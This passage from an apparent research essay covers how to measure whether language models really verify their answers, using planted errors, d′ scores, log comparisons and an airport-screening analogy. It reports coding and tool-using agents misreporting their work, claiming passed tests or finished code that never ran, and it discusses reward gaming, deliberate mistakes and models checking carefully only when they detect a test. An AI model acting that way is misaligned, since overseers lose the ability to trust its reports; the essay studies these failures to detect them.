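Another method, Reflexion, has the model try again only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model approved all 300 of its answers, although 120 were marked wrong, including 24 that were unreadable. Its detection rate and false alarm rate were therefore both zero. Reflexion still looked fairly good in the comparison because the model never retried and so used little compute. Studies that let a model decide when to check should report how often it does.

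These results may not generalize far, because the models were small and had no special training in judging answers. Earlier work that Mirzaei cites found that a trained verifier could beat a majority vote at about 7 billion parameters. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply also favored repeated attempts, because a majority can still form when one long solution is cut off. On the harder benchmark, having the largest model choose among eight attempts scored 2.4 points lower than repeated attempts with equal compute. It scored 2.7 points higher when Mirzaei kept only the problems on which every method gave a readable answer.

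For a model that checks its work without being asked, an experimenter could compare whole solutions with and without checks. Suppose the model takes 1,000 tokens to reach an answer and 400 more to check it. Five checked solutions then use as many tokens as seven unchecked ones, so the experimenter would compare the majority answer of the five with that of the seven. If the seven do better, the checks may still catch errors, but the tokens would be better used on more solutions. The comparison works only for answers that can match exactly, which rules out tasks such as essays.

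### Comparing claims with logs

When a model acts through tools, its log can show that its claims are false. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a page of reservation details it had not captured. The agent then used the details to create two events in a real Google Calendar.

The easiest measure is whether an agent that reports passing tests ran any. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) automates this by comparing each final message with the commands the agent ran. But an agent can run tests and still claim too much. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Claude Code and Codex CLI, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps that could be checked. Across all its agents, the study still confirmed 13 messages that claimed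 too much. In one, Codex CLI said that it had implemented two functions, then admitted that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. Its code passed none of the study's hidden tests.

A test doesn't cover changes made after it, so its timing matters. In *AgentSWE*, six of the builders' reports on agents they had built from scratch conflicted with the logs. In four of the six, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The study found no such conflicts in the 21 reports where the builder admitted failure or partial completion.

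*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counts a claim of verification as supported only if a relevant test ran after the last change to the code. The study used this rule to measure the effect of a reminder. In the first phase, unsupported claims fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs. Over complete runs, including work that agents later resumed, they rose from 22 to 32. The rise could be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at the first phase would have thought that the reminder had worked. An AI assistant that could see the overall results judged the claims, so the judgments were not blind.

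The test result also has to support the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a tool and reported "All clean", although its log showed only that the tool had finished and had applied no fixes.

This measure is much weaker for checks a model makes only in writing. A program can redo any arithmetic that appears in the text, but if a model writes "I checked this" and shows no working, the text doesn't show whether it checked silently.

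### Phrases and detection during training

Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, and could run the planted-error test on each copy. These invented results show what they might find:

| Training step | Checking phrases per solution | Wrong drafts flagged | Right drafts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 55% | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 55% | 10% | 1.4 |
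| 1,500 | 14 | 35% | 10% | 0.9 |

For the first 500 steps, the model writes more checks and catches more errors. Over the next 500, the number of checking phrases nearly doubles but detection doesn't change, so the model is writing more empty checks. By step 1,500, it writes seven times as many phrases as at the start and catches fewer errors. The incentive argument predicts roughly this sequence under a form reward if most of the model's early checks are real.

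In Kou and colleagues' test of OLMo-3, both the frequency of "wait" and d′ rose after reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the checks becoming emptier in that case, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether d′ peaked somewhere in between.

Developers should measure error detection on two sets of drafts. A fixed set keeps the difficulty the same throughout training, so changes in detection reflect changes in the model. They also need a fresh set written by each copy of the model, because Kumar and colleagues found that a model can get better at fixing another model's errors without getting better at fixing its own.

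Flat detection has an innocent explanation if the model already catches nearly every planted error.

### False threats in airport scans

Airports have long planted errors for human checkers to find. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. Schwaninger and Wales note that the principle is older than airport screening. By 1964, people had discussed it for radar operators and factory inspectors.

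One purpose is to make threats less rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage search, people missed four times as large a share of the targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes such changes mainly to the threshold rather than to d′. People can still tell targets from harmless objects, but they need more evidence before they report one. These experiments directly support the idea that people check less well when errors are rare, which the hospital studies only hinted at.

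Planted targets can reduce the problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment with 32 students, adding planted targets, each followed by feedback, raised detection of the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a measurable rise in false alarms. But in another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared among the planted targets.

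Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. These were all simulated searches, so they can't establish that projected threats help screeners find real bombs.

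*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that projected threats measure the ability to detect real ones. The study covered about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who caught more projected threats did better in the covert tests, and their odds of success rose by almost half for each standard deviation increase in their projected-threat score.

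The airport couldn't calculate d′, because it had no usable false alarm rate. Its system counted how many bags screeners rejected, but many of those contained oversized liquids or electronics that the passenger should have taken out. An experimenter who edits a model's drafts doesn't have this problem, because they know which drafts are right.

A testing program is also useless if nobody looks at the results. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office found that some American airports had not reported their screeners' scores and that the national agency had done little to analyze the data.

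### What to reward

Suppose a trainer pays 1 point for every wrong draft that a model flags and deducts a penalty for every right draft it flags. The three models from the first example would earn:

| Reward rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each draft with a checking phrase | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 1 point for each error flagged | 150 | 20 | 190 |
| Same, minus 0.25 for each false alarm | 140 | 10 | 0 |
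| Same, minus 1 for each false alarm | 110 | −20 | −570 |

Paying for phrases doesn't favor any of the models, and paying for detections alone favors C. A penalty for false alarms puts A first.

The penalty has to be large enough that indiscriminate flagging doesn't pay. If a share p of the drafts is wrong, a flag placed at random earns p − (1 − p)·k on average, where k is the penalty. This is zero or less when

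k ≥ p/(1 − p)

If 20% of the drafts are wrong, k must be at least 0.25. In a balanced batch, where half are wrong, k must be at least 1.

The penalty also determines how sure the model should be before it objects. With a penalty of k, flagging a draft raises the model's expected score when the chance that the draft is wrong exceeds k/(1 + k), which is 20% for a penalty of 0.25 and 50% for a penalty of 1. A developer can set the penalty according to how much harm a false alarm does. If the penalty is too high, a model with weak checks, such as B, scores higher by never objecting.

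A trainer should reward repaired answers, but SCoRe's bonus for repairs could also reward deliberate mistakes. One way to avoid this is to give the bonus only for repairing drafts that the trainer supplies, including stored examples of the model's own past errors, and to keep an ordinary outcome reward for new answers.

Training should not reward models just for using phrases that announce a check. Deng and colleagues' minimum for reflective words helped offset a reward for brevity, but weakening that reward might have had the same effect.

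The model should also be free to choose when to check, with a small penalty for length to discourage checks that are unlikely to find anything. A model with that choice may never check, however, just as Mirzaei's smallest model never chose to try again. Rewarding correct verdicts should reduce that risk, but the trainer needs an answer key or a separate grader because self-grading went so badly.

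Finally, developers should reserve some kinds of error for testing. They might train on arithmetic slips and forgotten cases, and test on misread questions. Becker's students improved only at finding the kinds of target the experimenters had planted, and models may have the same limitation.

Previous experiments have tested some of these choices separately, but not the whole combination.

### Objections to the measures

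Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, for models as well as hospitals, and airport data support this concern. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught 79% of the real items in covert tests, a smaller share than they caught of projected threats. Screeners interviewed for *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) said that some projected threats were in places so obvious that no terrorist would choose them.

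The airport scores still separated better screeners from worse ones, so planted errors should remain useful for comparing two models or two stages of training, unless training improves only the detection of planted errors. Developers should therefore also measure how often the model catches its own wrong answers, which requires only an answer key.

A model that recognizes the test is harder to deal with. Airports have a mild form of this problem, since a projected bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 screeners 600 images from an airport, each with its projected threat for some screeners and without it for others. About one threat in six was visibly out of line with its surroundings. The researchers estimated that without this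 flaw, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

That is a small effect, but it could be much larger for language models, which can pick up on a number or phrase they would not have written. Rewording the correct drafts helps, because a model that reacts to signs of editing instead of to errors will flag those drafts too, and its d′ will fall. Rewording doesn't help if the model recognizes the situation as a test and checks carefully only then. To detect that, a developer would have to compare the test results with errors found later in ordinary use, such as bugs in code the model said it had checked.

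Goodhart's law may also apply to error detection once training rewards it. A model can't raise its d′ just by writing more, so d′ is harder to game than a count of checking phrases. But the model could still learn shortcuts, such as flagging any number that looks out of place.

Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, and screeners can also get to know the images. Buser and colleagues studied an airport that replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Scores there rose over the four years, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity. Scores also became less informative as they approached the maximum. At first, 93 projected threats per screener were enough to tell better screeners from worse ones with a given reliability, but by the end the same reliability required 189.

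Developers can respond by replacing the planted errors often and tracking scores on tests kept out of training. If scores rise on the rewarded tests but not on the held-out ones, the model has probably learned to pass the rewarded tests without getting better at catching errors in general. This comparison detects gaming but doesn't prevent it, and it stops working if developers keep adjusting the training until scores on the held-out tests also rise.

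Visible checks that show their working may be useful to readers even when they catch no errors. For example, a reader can confirm "340 + 68 = 408" in a few seconds. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* recommends that agents put the evidence for each claim next to the claim, though the effect of this placement on readers' decisions is untested.

A bare statement such as "I have verified this" gives a reader nothing to confirm. It could do harm if readers then check less carefully themselves, as early-career nurses seemed to do when they knew a colleague would check after them.

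An experiment could settle this by giving readers the same mixture of right and wrong answers with no check, a bare claim to have checked, or a worked check. The experimenters would then calculate d′ for the readers instead of the model. If worked checks raised d′, developers would have a good reason to ask for them whether or not they helped the model. If bare claims lowered it, developers would have a reason to train models not to write them.
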